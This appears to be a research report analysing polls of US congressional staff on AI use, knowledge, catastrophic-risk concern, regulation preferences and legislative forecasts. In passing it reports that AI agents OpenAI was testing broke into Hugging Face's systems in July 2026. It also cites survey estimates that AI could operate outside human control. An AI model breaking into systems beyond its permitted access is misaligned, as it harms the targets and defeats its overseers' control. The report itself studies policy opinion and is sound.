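The Post reported that roughly half of the House's 6,000 Copilot licences, or about 3,000, were in use, a figure that does not depend on what staff say about themselves. This is a minimum for AI use in the House, because many aides use ChatGPT or Claude instead, sometimes through personal accounts. Copilot also refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, which makes it less useful to a press secretary.

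Network records give a reason to think that Capitol Pulse's figure for House aides, 27 percent, is about right. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a paper on AI in congressional offices, cites internal scans of House network traffic suggesting that up to a quarter of the chamber's staff used generative AI regularly. The scans and the poll were probably not from the same period, and the scans would miss aides who used a chatbot over their phone's data connection.

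Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* checked the Congressional Record and every bill from the 118th and 119th Congresses with Pangram, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. In the latest three months examined, Pangram classed 25 percent of documents submitted to the Record as AI-generated. It classed about 3 percent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26 percent of extensions of remarks, which are written statements, mostly congratulations and tributes, that members add to the Record without delivering them. The House used AI much more than the Senate, even after Decker allowed for its younger members and its larger number of written statements.

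The House's lead in Decker's data agrees with the Capitol Pulse figures, although a commenter from POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, pointed out that differences in the tools each chamber had approved might explain it. The percentages are much less useful as a measure of how many aides use AI, because a single aide can write dozens of tributes with a chatbot, and aides may also use AI every day for work that doesn't appear in the Record, such as summarising reports.

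Pangram may also flag human-written tributes as AI-generated, because tributes follow a formula even when people write them. Decker describes the software as exceptionally accurate, but his data include no Congress from before ChatGPT existed, since the 118th opened in January 2023, shortly after its release. Testing tributes from 2015 would show how often Pangram misclassifies human-written ones.

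Decker first reported that aides who change offices take their AI habits with them, which would have meant that staff drive adoption more than members do. He later found an error in how he had adjusted for the general rise in AI use, and the effect disappeared when he corrected it. The post's introduction still contains the original claim, though Decker has withdrawn it.

### What staff know about AI's abilities

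An aide can use a chatbot every day and have little idea what frontier AI can do. Shortening press releases with Copilot, for example, gives an aide no reason to learn how well the most capable models write software, find security flaws or work on a task for hours without help. Other aides may have read a good deal about these capabilities without ever using a chatbot. For legislation on frontier AI, knowing what the models can do matters more than using a chatbot, but no published survey seems to have tested congressional staff on this knowledge. None has turned up from POPVOX Foundation, the Bipartisan Policy Center, the House administration or the programmes that train staff.

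Trainers' impressions are the main substitute. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that staff in every training session she had given on Capitol Hill felt behind and unsure of what the rules permit. Wilson, who works for POPVOX Foundation, added in her interview with Tews that many staffers had still never logged on to ChatGPT or written a prompt. Both accounts come from one person's experience, and offices that ask for training may know less than others. Wilson was also using the testimony to ask Congress for $1 million to set up an office that would train members and staff in AI. But her description fits the 44 percent in Capitol Pulse who did not use AI at work.

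There is even less evidence on how well staff know AI policy. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says aides often come to him with only the instruction "my boss wants to do something on AI". His organisation runs a fellowship that trains congressional and administration staff in AI policy, so the aides he meets are those looking for help.

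Counting who attends training would not fill the gap, because much of the training is about using AI tools. An aide could learn to use them and still not know whether a frontier model can carry out a cyberattack. The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists a new class called "AI and Legislative Writing" and extra Copilot lessons through the online service LinkedIn Learning. In the first half of 2026, 101 people earned LinkedIn Learning credits across all subjects. POPVOX Foundation's newsletter Keeping Pace advises aides to tell a chatbot where they work and whom they represent, so that it gives better answers.

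A real test of what staff know about AI would need questions with known answers, such as the longest software task the best models can finish unaided, or whether AI had solved a particular problem by a given date. Each survey would need new questions because the right answers change within months.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people with national security experience between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, within a few years. These forecasts are opinions, which may be well or badly informed. The respondents included leaders from the legislative branch, but Mauro gives no separate results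 for them. Of all respondents, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, while most congressional aides have had far less contact with the subject.

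## How worried staff are about AI, including catastrophe

Only one published question about the dangers of AI seems to have been put specifically to congressional staff. In September 2023, LSG asked senior staffers how important it was to their member that Congress prioritise laws to mitigate the potential risks of AI development. Sixty-three percent said it was important to their member, and 14 percent said it was unimportant. No published staff poll seems to have included a question about catastrophic risk.

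### The September 2023 question

Punchbowl News' original slide is undated, but its year-end slide deck, *The Canvass 2023* (2023), places the question in the September Capitol Hill edition, one of five that LSG ran that year. Punchbowl does not seem to have published that edition's sample size or exact dates.

| Importance to the staffer's member | All (%) | Democratic offices (%) | Republican offices (%) |
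|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 63 | 71 | 55 |
| Neither, or don't know | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| Unimportant | 14 | 7 | 22 |

The total of 63 percent is the exact midpoint of the two parties' figures, so the parties must have counted about equally in it.

The 16-point party gap could be due to chance, but the sample size needed to check this is missing. The nearest edition with a known sample size is the previous one, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill June 2023 Edition* (2023), which lists 146 respondents, 73 from each party. With that sample, the margin of error on the gap would be just over 15 points, slightly less than the gap itself. With the February 2024 sample of 58 Democrats and 60 Republicans, the margin would be about 17 points, more than the gap. LSG would have needed about 68 respondents from each party for the gap to exceed the margin of error.

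Another question in the September edition suggests that it had roughly that many. Asked which issues would matter most in President Biden's re-election campaign, 1 percent of Democratic staffers included the withdrawal from Afghanistan. One person rounds to 1 percent only in a group of 67 or more. Weighting could produce the same figure in a smaller group, and LSG seems to have weighted at least one other edition. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

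The partisan gap in "unimportant" answers is more reliable, at 15 points with a margin of error of 11 or 12. Republican staffers were about three times as likely as Democratic ones to say the issue was unimportant to their member. Most Republican staffers in the sample (55 percent) still said "important", but with 73 respondents that is too close to half to establish a majority among all Republican offices.

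### What the wording leaves open

LSG asked about "potential risks associated with artificial intelligence (AI) development" without naming a particular harm, so an aide could take the phrase to mean faked campaign videos, lost jobs, or machines that nobody can switch off. The 63 percent could therefore include people who worried only about deepfakes as well as people who feared human extinction. Elections were probably on many people's minds. When Punchbowl News (2023) reported the result in its year-end newsletter, the only dangers it mentioned were cyber and AI-driven meddling in the 2024 elections.

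The question also measures priority rather than worry. LSG had asked directly about worry that April, after two American banks failed. When asked how concerned their member was about "the potential for systemic financial risk", 52 percent of staffers said concerned and 29 percent unconcerned. LSG could have asked in the same way how concerned the member was that AI would help someone make a biological weapon. Instead it asked whether Congress should prioritize legislation, and the answer depends partly on what the member thinks of legislation. A Republican who is frightened of AI but distrusts federal rules might well be counted as "unimportant", and a Democrat might want a law as a precaution even while thinking the dangers are modest.

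Some of the party gap may therefore be about regulation. LSG's bank question asked only about concern, and the parties were almost level, at 50 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. Banks are a different subject, so this is only a hint, but it shows that Republican aides were willing to describe their members as worried when the question did not commit them to a bill.

It was also easier for LSG's respondents to call AI important, because they did not have to rank it above anything else, while Penta's had to choose three areas out of 18. The 63 percent is a net figure, which presumably combines "very important" and "somewhat important". Punchbowl did not publish the two separately, so we can't tell how many members felt strongly.

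The heading on Punchbowl's original slide correctly attributes this opinion to the members, but Punchbowl was later less clear about whose opinion it was. In the year-end slides the heading became "most thought it was IMPORTANT", and the newsletter reported that most Hill staffers "believe it's important for Congress to pass legislation to curb the risks of AI".

The result is best read as a record of September 2023, when Congress was still learning about AI and had not yet divided over preemption. AI models have since become far more capable and some of the dangers are no longer hypothetical, so a staffer who answered "neither" in 2023 may now have a definite view. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. On 9 September OpenAI contacted a number of congressional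 offices to urge members to act, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

### Polls that name a catastrophe

The staff polls since then have asked about AI use, regulation and the prospects of legislation. No staff poll from before or after the incidents of July 2026 has turned up that mentions extinction, loss of control, biological weapons or AI-driven cyberattacks, so there seems to be no public measure of how worried congressional staff are about catastrophe. Penta may have private results, since it keeps most of its data for its own use.

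Pollsters could ask staff about AI catastrophe. Members of Congress discussed fears of "destruction" at a roundtable in April 2026, according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), and voters have already been polled on theQuestion. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (the 25 percent in the title leaves out those who also ranked AI among their top two issues). The most likely reason staff polls don't ask about catastrophe is commercial. People who pay for news about Congress mostly want to know which bills will pass, and an aide's estimate of the odds of disaster helps little with that.

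### A survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey shows how such questions can be asked, though its respondents are not a sample of congressional staff. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of them had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service.

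The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a web summary of the survey, puts the share of respondents with congressional experience at 17 percent. This figure combines past and present members, staff and employees of support agencies. The summary doesn't state whether the 17 percent is of all respondents or only of those with government experience, so the group has between about 16 and 19 people. Even if the institute published separate results for them, the margin of error would be more than 20 points, assuming a random sample.

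The respondents probably also differ from ordinary aides in how much they think about AI. Nearly all had worked on AI policy, and they agreed to answer some 70 questions for the AI Risk Barometer. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, though enthusiasts for military AI also had a reason to. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, also runs a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute helped develop the questions.

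This survey named specific outcomes and, for some, asked for the probability that they would happen by a given date, whereas LSG had asked about "potential risks".

| Subject | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Main survey | Median estimate 33 percent; middle half of answers from 15 to 75 percent |
| AI causing a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | Main survey | 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance; one in four saw at least 10 percent |
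| AI raising the risk of bioweapon development | 25 specialists in weapons of mass destruction | 33 percent said it already does; 37 percent said it will within two to three years |
| AI finding software flaws and turning them into weapons | 42 cybersecurity specialists | 52 percent called this a critical risk |

The typical respondent put the chance of losing control of AI within ten years at one in three, yet only 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of 10 million deaths by 2050, so the rest presumably put it lower. Most respondents must therefore have thought that losing control would usually lead to far fewer deaths than that, even though the institute describes the question as being about a loss of control that people could not reverse. An aide who said yes to a vague question about "losing control of AI" might mean a rogue program that does some expensive damage. A poll of staff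 would have to ask about loss of control and mass death separately to find out what they meant.

The answers on loss of control are also easy to misreport. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, states that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full report, 33 percent is the median probability, which means that half the respondents gave that figure or a lower one. The published range shows that at least a quarter of respondents answered 75 percent or more, and the median shows that no more than half answered above 33 percent, so between a quarter and a half thought loss of control more likely than not. The press release's figure falls within that range and could be right by accident. Mauro records that at the launch event Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident"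 that AI would operate outside human control within the decade, but a median of 33 percent does not support that.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the actual risk at or above their own limit. That includes anyone whose estimate exactly matched their limit, who may find the current risk acceptable. If the same people answered throughout, at least a fifth of respondents put the chance of catastrophe below 5 percent but still at or above the most they would accept. Two aides who both put the risk at 2 percent may therefore disagree about whether that is alarming.

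When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries, such as hostile states or terrorists, in their top three. Only 39 percent did so for people gradually ceding decisions to AI, even though the group gave high odds of losing control. Congressional staff might well have the same priorities, since Congress is more familiar with foreign enemies than with the problem of losing control of AI. But that is a guess, and LSG's 2023 wording would not have distinguished the two concerns.

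Very few people answered the specialist questions. Seventy percent thought AI already raised the risk of bioweapon development or would within three years, but with 25 respondents, the margin of error is about 18 points. One speaker quoted by Mauro said 70 percent believed AI already raised the risk, more than double the published 33 percent.

The survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. None of the cybersecurity specialists was highly confident that operators could detect an AI agent that exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight percent said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology press release that she was sure the later incidents would have influenced the results.

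## What regulation staff prefer

CNCT has asked congressional aides three questions about the government's role in AI. Most aides said that the government rather than private industry should regulate AI, most wanted both federal and state rules, and most opposed government ownership stakes in AI companies. HillFaith again gives no sample sizes or full questions. The answers mostly concern who should have authority over AI and give almost no detail about what aides think the rules should require.

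### Government or private industry

Asked who should regulate AI, 86 percent of aides chose the government. The share was 96 percent among Democratic aides and 77 percent among Republican aides, and the rest in each party chose private industry. HillFaith's report is undated, but it may be one of the earlier reports on aides' views of AI mentioned in a PR Newswire press release of 13 January 2026 about another Capitol Pulse poll.

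Each party's figures add up to 100, so CNCT seems to have offered only two answers, with no "both", "neither" or "don't know", though HillFaith could have left the undecided out of its percentages. A two-way choice pushes people towards answering "government", because governments ordinarily do the regulating. Many real arrangements mix the two, with an agency enforcing standards that companies helped to write. The White House's own framework for AI legislation favours existing agencies and industry-led standards over a new regulator, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Aides who like that light approach would probably have answered "government", as would aides who want every large model to need a licence.

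The 23 percent of Republican aides who chose industry are the more informative group, because they did so even though the question made it easy to say "government". HillFaith called aides "nearly unanimous" in its headline, which fits the Democrats much better than the Republicans.

Policy aides were about as likely as other respondents to choose industry. Fifteen percent of them did, compared with 14 percent of communications aides and 14 percent of all respondents, though HillFaith also sees a possible core of support for industry among policy aides. The figures by age are unreliable because they are inconsistent with the total.

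NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson called on the leading AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately. Johnson was talking about whether the government should slow AI development, so a Republican aide could agree with him and still want the government to write rules against deepfakes or fraud.

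### The fight over state laws

CNCT's second question was about which level of government should make the rules, which was in dispute at the time. States had been passing AI laws while Congress mostly had not. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Axios. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer.

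Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to get it through Congress. The first attempt was a moratorium in section 43201(c) of a budget bill, which would have barred states and local governments from regulating AI models and systems for ten years (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). That summer, 99 senators voted it down. In the autumn, Republicans considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, surveyed its members and opposed the idea by a supermajority. House Republican leaders left preemption out of the bill in early December, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters they would look for another way to pass it.

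Axios reports that the defence bill proposal would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. President Trump, however, described the goal as "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. S&P Global (2025) quotes Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who also wanted a single standard but objected that only Congress could enact one. Trump then issued an executive order against state rules on 11 December.

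Republicans were divided over preemption. Axios lists prominent Trump supporters, state lawmakers, attorneys general and members of Congress among the opponents of preemption. A few months later, Axios found Republican legislators in several states who wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House. These divisions make it less surprising that CNCT found Republican aides who wanted to keep a role for the states.

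### Federal rules, state rules or both

On CNCT's four-option question, 57 percent of aides chose a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation, 37 percent federal regulation only, 3 percent state regulation only, and 3 percent regulation by presidential executive order. HillFaith reports that 57.5 percent of Republican aides and 57 percent of Democratic aides chose the combination, but gives no party figures for the other options.

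This report is also undated. It links to an earlier HillFaith story on the Senate filibuster, which PR Newswire carried on 25 November 2025, and the Institute for Family Studies wrote about the report's AI result on 3 February 2026. HillFaith therefore published the report between those dates, either just before Trump's order or soon after it.

The word "reasonable" probably raised the figure for the combination, since none of the other options, at least as HillFaith describes them, came with a flattering adjective. The word also left each aide to decide how much the states should do. Aides who wanted California's law to stand could have chosen the same option as aides who wanted states to regulate only how their own police departments use AI. CNCT could measure the effect by asking half its respondents the same question without the word.

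HillFaith describes the 37 percent as backing "the Trump approach", which is doubtful for two reasons. First, the proposal that had just failed in Congress would have removed state rules without adding federal ones, and an aide who chose "federal regulation only" may have wanted strict federal rules and strongly disliked that proposal. Second, some of the 57 percent may be comfortable with the framework the White House later proposed, in March 2026. Under it, Congress would override "unduly burdensome" state AI laws but leave states their generally applicable laws and control over their own use of AI, which someone could fairly call a reasonable combination. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws regulating AI models for three years, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*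 (2026). It is hard to say how many of the 57 percent would support it.

The share of each party's aides who chose federal rules only is missing, but a rough minimum can be worked out. About 43 percent of each party's aides chose something other than the combination. State-only rules and executive orders together drew 6 percent of all respondents, which is at most 12 percent of one party if the parties were equally represented. That leaves at least 31 percent of each party's aides who chose federal rules only. So a sizeable minority of Democratic aides wanted AI rules to come from the federal government alone, while Democrats in Congress were fighting preemption. These aides probably had a different federal law in mind from the one Trump wanted.

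Republican men and women also answered differently, although the two parties' overall results were close. HillFaith reports that 77 percent of Republican women chose the combination, the highest figure for any group, compared with 57.5 percent of all Republicans. If women made up more than about 28 percent of the Republican respondents, fewer than half of the Republican men chose it. For example, if 13 of 40 Republican respondents were women, the published percentages would mean that 10 of the women and 13 of the 27 men chose the combination, which is only 48 percent of the men. In a sample that small, a gap of this size could be due to chance, so it may not exist among Republican aides in general.

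Only 3 percent chose executive orders. Congressional aides have an obvious reason to dislike them, since an order bypasses the people they work for.

### How the first two answers fit together

Eighty-six percent of aides wanted the government to regulate AI, while only 37 percent wanted federal rules alone. These results are consistent because the only alternative in the first question was private industry. An aide who wants Congress and the states to share the work would answer "government" to the first question and "combination" to the second. HillFaith used "the feds" in its headline and both "the government" and "the federal government" in its text, so the option that aides saw may not have mentioned the federal level.

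In the second question, all the options except state-only rules involve the federal government, and together they drew 97 percent. That is more than the 86 percent in the first question because the second did not offer private industry as an option, so aides who would rather leave AI to companies had to pick something else. Some may have picked federal rules only, because they thought companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than 50.

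The party gap is 19 points on the first question and half a point on the second, probably because the second does not measure how much regulation people want. A Republican might want to keep state rules because they support states' rights or want to protect children online, and a Democrat might want to keep them because Congress isn't passing any of its own. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found a clear party divide among members, with Democrats mostly wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favouring a hands-off approach. Aides could be divided in the same way and still give the answers that CNCT recorded.

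### Lobbyists prefer Congress

No other published poll seems to have asked congressional staff whether AI rules should be federal or state. When LSG asked about preemption in November 2025, it asked only for a forecast. The closest comparison is a survey of lobbyists, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026), for which LSG surveyed 187 senior people from companies, lobbying firms, trade associations, nonprofits and think tanks from 2 to 20 March 2026. Their answer was nearly the opposite of the aides'.

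| Who should regulate AI | Congressional aides, Capitol Pulse (%) | Lobbyists, The Canvass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 37 ("only") | 71 ("primarily", by Congress) |
| Federal and state governments together | 57 ("reasonable combination") | 26 ("shared equally") |
| States | 3 ("only") | 1 ("primarily") |
| Another answer | 3 (executive orders) | 2 (no regulation) |

The wording accounts for some of the difference. Someone who wants a strong federal law that leaves a few matters to the states would probably choose the combination from CNCT's options, because the alternative is federal rules only. The same person would choose Congress from LSG's options, because "primarily" leaves room for the states and "shared equally" gives them too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the public a third version, which level of government should take the lead, and 52 percent said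 the federal government.

Lobbyists also have their own reasons to prefer that Congress set the rules. Many work for companies that would have to follow every state's rules if states regulated, and lobbyists do most of their work with Congress. When LSG asked them about prediction markets, where people bet on future events, 60 percent also wanted regulation to be mainly federal, which is some evidence that lobbyists prefer federal rules in general.

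The party gap is harder to attribute to wording. Among the lobbyists, 36 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans wanted AI regulation shared equally, a 17-point gap with a margin of error of about 13 points. On a question about prediction markets with nearly identical answer choices, the parties were only 4 points apart. So Democratic and Republican lobbyists disagreed about the states' role in AI specifically, as one would expect after a year of argument over preemption. If LSG asked congressional aides the same question, they might well split by party too, which would suggest that the word "reasonable" produced the near-perfect agreement CNCT found. But they might not, since aides don't have to consider a client's compliance costs.

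CNCT's question didn't include a "no regulation" option, but this probably made little difference. When LSG offered lobbyists that option, only 2 percent chose it, and the share was also 2 percent among Republican lobbyists.

### Government stakes in AI companies

In its third question, CNCT asked aides whether the government should own stakes in private companies that make AI products, and 63% were opposed. HillFaith's undated report probably appeared in late November 2025 or later, since it links to the same filibuster story. HillFaith notes that the federal government already had some kind of stake in semiconductors, quantum computing, defence, housing finance and steel.

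HillFaith gives the percentages for the four answers separately for each party. They add up to 100 in both, so the totals for and against are easy to work out.

| Answer | Democratic aides (%) | Republican aides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 67 | 30 |
| Somewhat oppose | 5 | 24 |
| **Total opposed (calculated)** | **72** | **54** |
| Somewhat support | 17 | 37 |
| Strongly support | 11 | 9 |
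| **Total in support (calculated)** | **28** | **46** |

More than half of each party's respondents opposed government stakes, but Democrats opposed them much more strongly. Democrats were 18 points more likely than Republicans to oppose them at all and 37 points more likely to oppose them strongly. Among opponents, 93 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 56 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans chose one of the two "somewhat" answers.

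The difference in strength is also the more reliable finding. A 37-point gap would exceed the margin of error with about 13 aides from each party, while the 18-point gap would need about 54 from each. Nearly 600 Republican aides would have had to answer for 54 percent to establish a majority, so Republican aides as a whole may be evenly divided.

HillFaith was somewhat surprised that Democrats led the opposition, given their party's record of expanding the federal government. The most likely explanation is that aides were thinking of the administration then in office. In late 2025 or 2026, the Trump administration would have controlled any federal stake in an AI company, and Democratic aides had good reason to dislike that. Republicans who would normally object to state ownership may have objected less for the same reason. If so, the answers could reverse under a Democratic president.

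Staff preferences might also change with the form of ownership. OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" on the principle that Americans should share directly in the value AI creates. OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, thanked Senator Bernie Sanders for an idea that Lehane thought rested on the same principle, according to Sherman, Areas Munhoz and Brody. A Democratic aide might welcome a fund that paid dividends to citizens and still object to the president's appointees holding shares in OpenAI.

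None of this shows whether aides want strict rules. A government that owns part of a company profits when the company grows, which gives it a reason to regulate gently. An aide who is very worried about AI could oppose government stakes for that reason, or support them in the hope of giving the government some control.

HillFaith also reports that 88 percent of Democratic women were strongly opposed, and seems to give the same figure for Democratic House aides. The figure for House aides is doubtful. House aides seem to have made up about four-fifths of all respondents in other Capitol Pulse polls. If they made up the same share of Democratic respondents in this one, the strongly opposed House aides alone would be about 70 percent of the Democrats, more than the published total of 67 percent.

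### Rules that no pollster has asked staff about

Penta's survey supports the general finding that official Washington wants more regulation of AI. Between February and April 2026, 51 percent of its respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation, compared with 34 percent for cryptocurrencies and 27 percent for healthcare costs, according to Penta Group's chart. If respondents had chosen at random from the 18 areas listed, each area would have received about 17 percent. But not all of the respondents were from Congress, and "additional federal regulation" could mean safety tests for frontier AI or a single lenient standard that overrides state laws.

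No published staff poll seems to go further and ask about particular rules. Congress could, for instance:

- require a licence, meaning government permission, before a company trains or releases certain models;
- have the government or outside experts test a model for dangerous abilities before its release;
- decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm;
- make companies report serious incidents, as California does;
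- pause the development of the most capable models.

The five kinds of regulation vary widely in how much they would cost companies and slow their work. An aide who supports only incident reporting gave the same answer to CNCT's first question as an aide who wants all five. Speaker Johnson has ruled out a moratorium on AI development because he thinks the United States would lose its edge over China, and some of the 96 percent of Democratic aides who want government regulation may agree with him.

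Questions about specific policies would probably bring out more disagreement between the parties. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 that covered a range of possible policies. Republicans were consistently less supportive of regulation in general and of measures on unemployment, safety and fairness. The parties differed less on what AI would do than on what the government should do about it. Local officials are not congressional aides, and AI has changed a great deal since 2023, but the study shows that surveying policymakers about specific policies is practical. Pollsters have also asked voters about specific proposals. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers five that were then before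 Congress.

Aides now have actual bills to consider. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill. Ten days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described lawmakers as finding little agreement on what to do. CNCT asked its question about state laws at least five months before the Hugging Face break-in, and no newer version has turned up.

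## What staff expect Congress to pass

LSG has published four forecasts by senior staffers about AI legislation. In each, at most a quarter of respondents thought Congress was likely to pass the legislation. These figures don't measure whether respondents wanted it to pass.

The oldest forecast is on an undated slide from Punchbowl News. The slide is from the same set as the question about members and AI risk, so it probably also dates from September 2023. For each forecast, LSG listed several subjects and asked staff how likely Congress was to pass legislation on them.

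| When LSG asked | Subject, as worded | Deadline, as worded | All answering "likely" (%) | Democratic offices (%) | Republican offices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably September 2023 | "Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation" | "this year" | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| 5–23 February 2024 | "Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation" | "in 2024" | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 8–26 November 2025 | "Preemption of state AI rules" | "in 2026" | 25 | 11 | 38 |
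| April 2026 | "Federal AI framework" | "the 119th Congress" | 11 | 5 | 18 |

The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, so the 14 percent in February 2024 does not mean that staff gave AI regulation a 14 percent chance. If every staffer put the chance at 40 percent, they might all answer "unlikely" and the published figure would be zero.

Few of the respondents who thought passage likely were confident. The "likely" figures combine "very likely" and "somewhat likely", and only 1 percent chose "very likely" in February 2024 and 4 percent in November 2025. Those who thought passage unlikely were more confident, especially in 2024, when 43 percent of all respondents thought AI regulation very unlikely. In 2025, 22 percent thought preemption very unlikely.

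AI also ranked below most other subjects. It came ninth of 14 in February 2024, just ahead of changes to immigration law. Preemption came seventh of ten in November 2025. On the April 2026 slide from Punchbowl News, the AI framework tied for last of five with the SAVE America Act, a Republican bill on voter eligibility.

### Why the four figures are not a trend

LSG changed the subject of its question between rounds, so these numbers don't show that expectations of an AI law rose in 2025 and then fell sharply. Regulation puts limits on AI companies, while preemption removes limits that states have set, so a staffer could consistently expect one and not the other.

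Respondents may have interpreted "federal AI framework" differently. Some probably had in mind the White House's March framework, which includes preemption, and others may have thought of any national AI law.

The forecasts also covered different lengths of time, about three months in the September 2023 survey and about ten in the February 2024 survey. The two figures, 13 and 14 percent, are almost the same even though Congress had about three times as long to act in the second case, which may mean that staff had become more pessimistic. The November 2025 forecast covers about 13 months and the April 2026 forecast a little over eight, because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

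The answer choices also differ. In February 2024, respondents could choose "neither likely nor unlikely", and 12 percent did so for AI regulation. LSG had dropped that option by November 2025. If all 12 percent had answered "likely" instead, the 2024 figure would have been 26 percent, about the same as the 25 percent who later expected preemption. Probably only some of them would have, but part of the apparent rise may come from this change.

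The fall from 25 to 11 percent is too large to be chance unless fewer than about 35 people answered in April, and the slide gives no sample size. Even if the fall is real, it doesn't show that staff lost faith in preemption, because LSG did not ask about preemption again.

In February 2024, 16 percent of House staffers and 7 percent of Senate staffers expected Congress to pass AI regulation. In November 2025, 22 percent of House staffers and 34 percent of Senate staffers expected it to pass preemption. Neither difference exceeds its margin of error, and only 22 Senate staffers answered the November survey.

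We found no Canvass forecasts on AI by congressional staff from after April 2026, so we can't tell whether the Hugging Face break-in in July or the Senate's negotiations in September changed their expectations.

### Why Republicans were likelier to expect preemption

The parties were never more than 5 points apart on AI regulation, but Republican staffers were more hopeful about preemption by 27 points. The margin of error on that gap is about 17 points, so the gap among all senior staffers could be anywhere from 10 to 44 points.

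Control of Congress explains much of the gap between the parties. In November 2025, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency, Republican staffers were more hopeful than Democratic staffers on all ten subjects in Punchbowl News' tables. The gap averaged 18 points on the nine subjects other than preemption. In the February 2024 tables, from when Republicans held only the House, Democratic staffers were more hopeful on seven of the 13 subjects other than AI, and Republican staffers on six.

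About two-thirds of the gap on preemption therefore comes from the general optimism of the party in power. The other 9 points could be due to chance or to something particular to AI. The gap between the parties was larger only on energy permitting (39 points) and tariff relief for farmers (28).

Staffers in the majority might expect more because their own leaders decide what gets a vote. During the November survey, or very close to it, two Republican aides told Axios that House Republican leaders were preparing a proposal to block state AI laws. Democratic staffers may have known less about how serious the effort was. But Republican staffers' hopes for their party may also have influenced their forecasts.

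LSG didn't ask whether respondents wanted preemption, so its tables don't show whether they expected it because of what they knew or because they hoped for it. Most Republican aides in the Capitol Pulse poll preferred a mix of federal and state rules. If the same was true of the Republicans in the Canvass, many of those who expected preemption may not have especially wanted it.

Staffers' forecasts can match their party's wishes without being wishful thinking. In February 2024, 53 percent of Democratic staffers and 17 percent of Republican staffers expected Congress to fund humanitarian aid for Gaza. Congress approved the aid that April as part of a larger foreign aid package. Democratic staffers were more often right, perhaps because they knew what their leaders would insist on.

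In April 2026 the gap between the parties on the AI framework was 13 points, the smallest of the five on the slide. It shrank because few staffers in either party expected the framework to pass. Republican staffers were still about three and a half times as likely as Democrats to expect it, the same ratio as for preemption. If the sample was similar to November's, the margin of error for the gap would also be about 13 points.

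### What lobbyists expected

LSG has asked similar questions of lobbyists, who have party loyalties but don't work for the majority or the minority. On one slide from Punchbowl News, 21 percent of 173 lobbyists thought Congress was likely to pass "AI standards", including 17 percent of the Democrats and 25 percent of the Republicans. The slide is undated and refers to legislation "in 2025", but all 12 of its subjects reappear in the March 2026 lobbyist survey, so it probably comes from January 2026 and the year is a mistake.

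By March the figure had fallen 11 points to 10 percent, with 5 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans, according to Punchbowl News. The fall is larger than the margin of error of about 7 points. But the lobbyists had lost confidence in Congress generally, and their expectations for the other 11 subjects fell by an average of 16 points.

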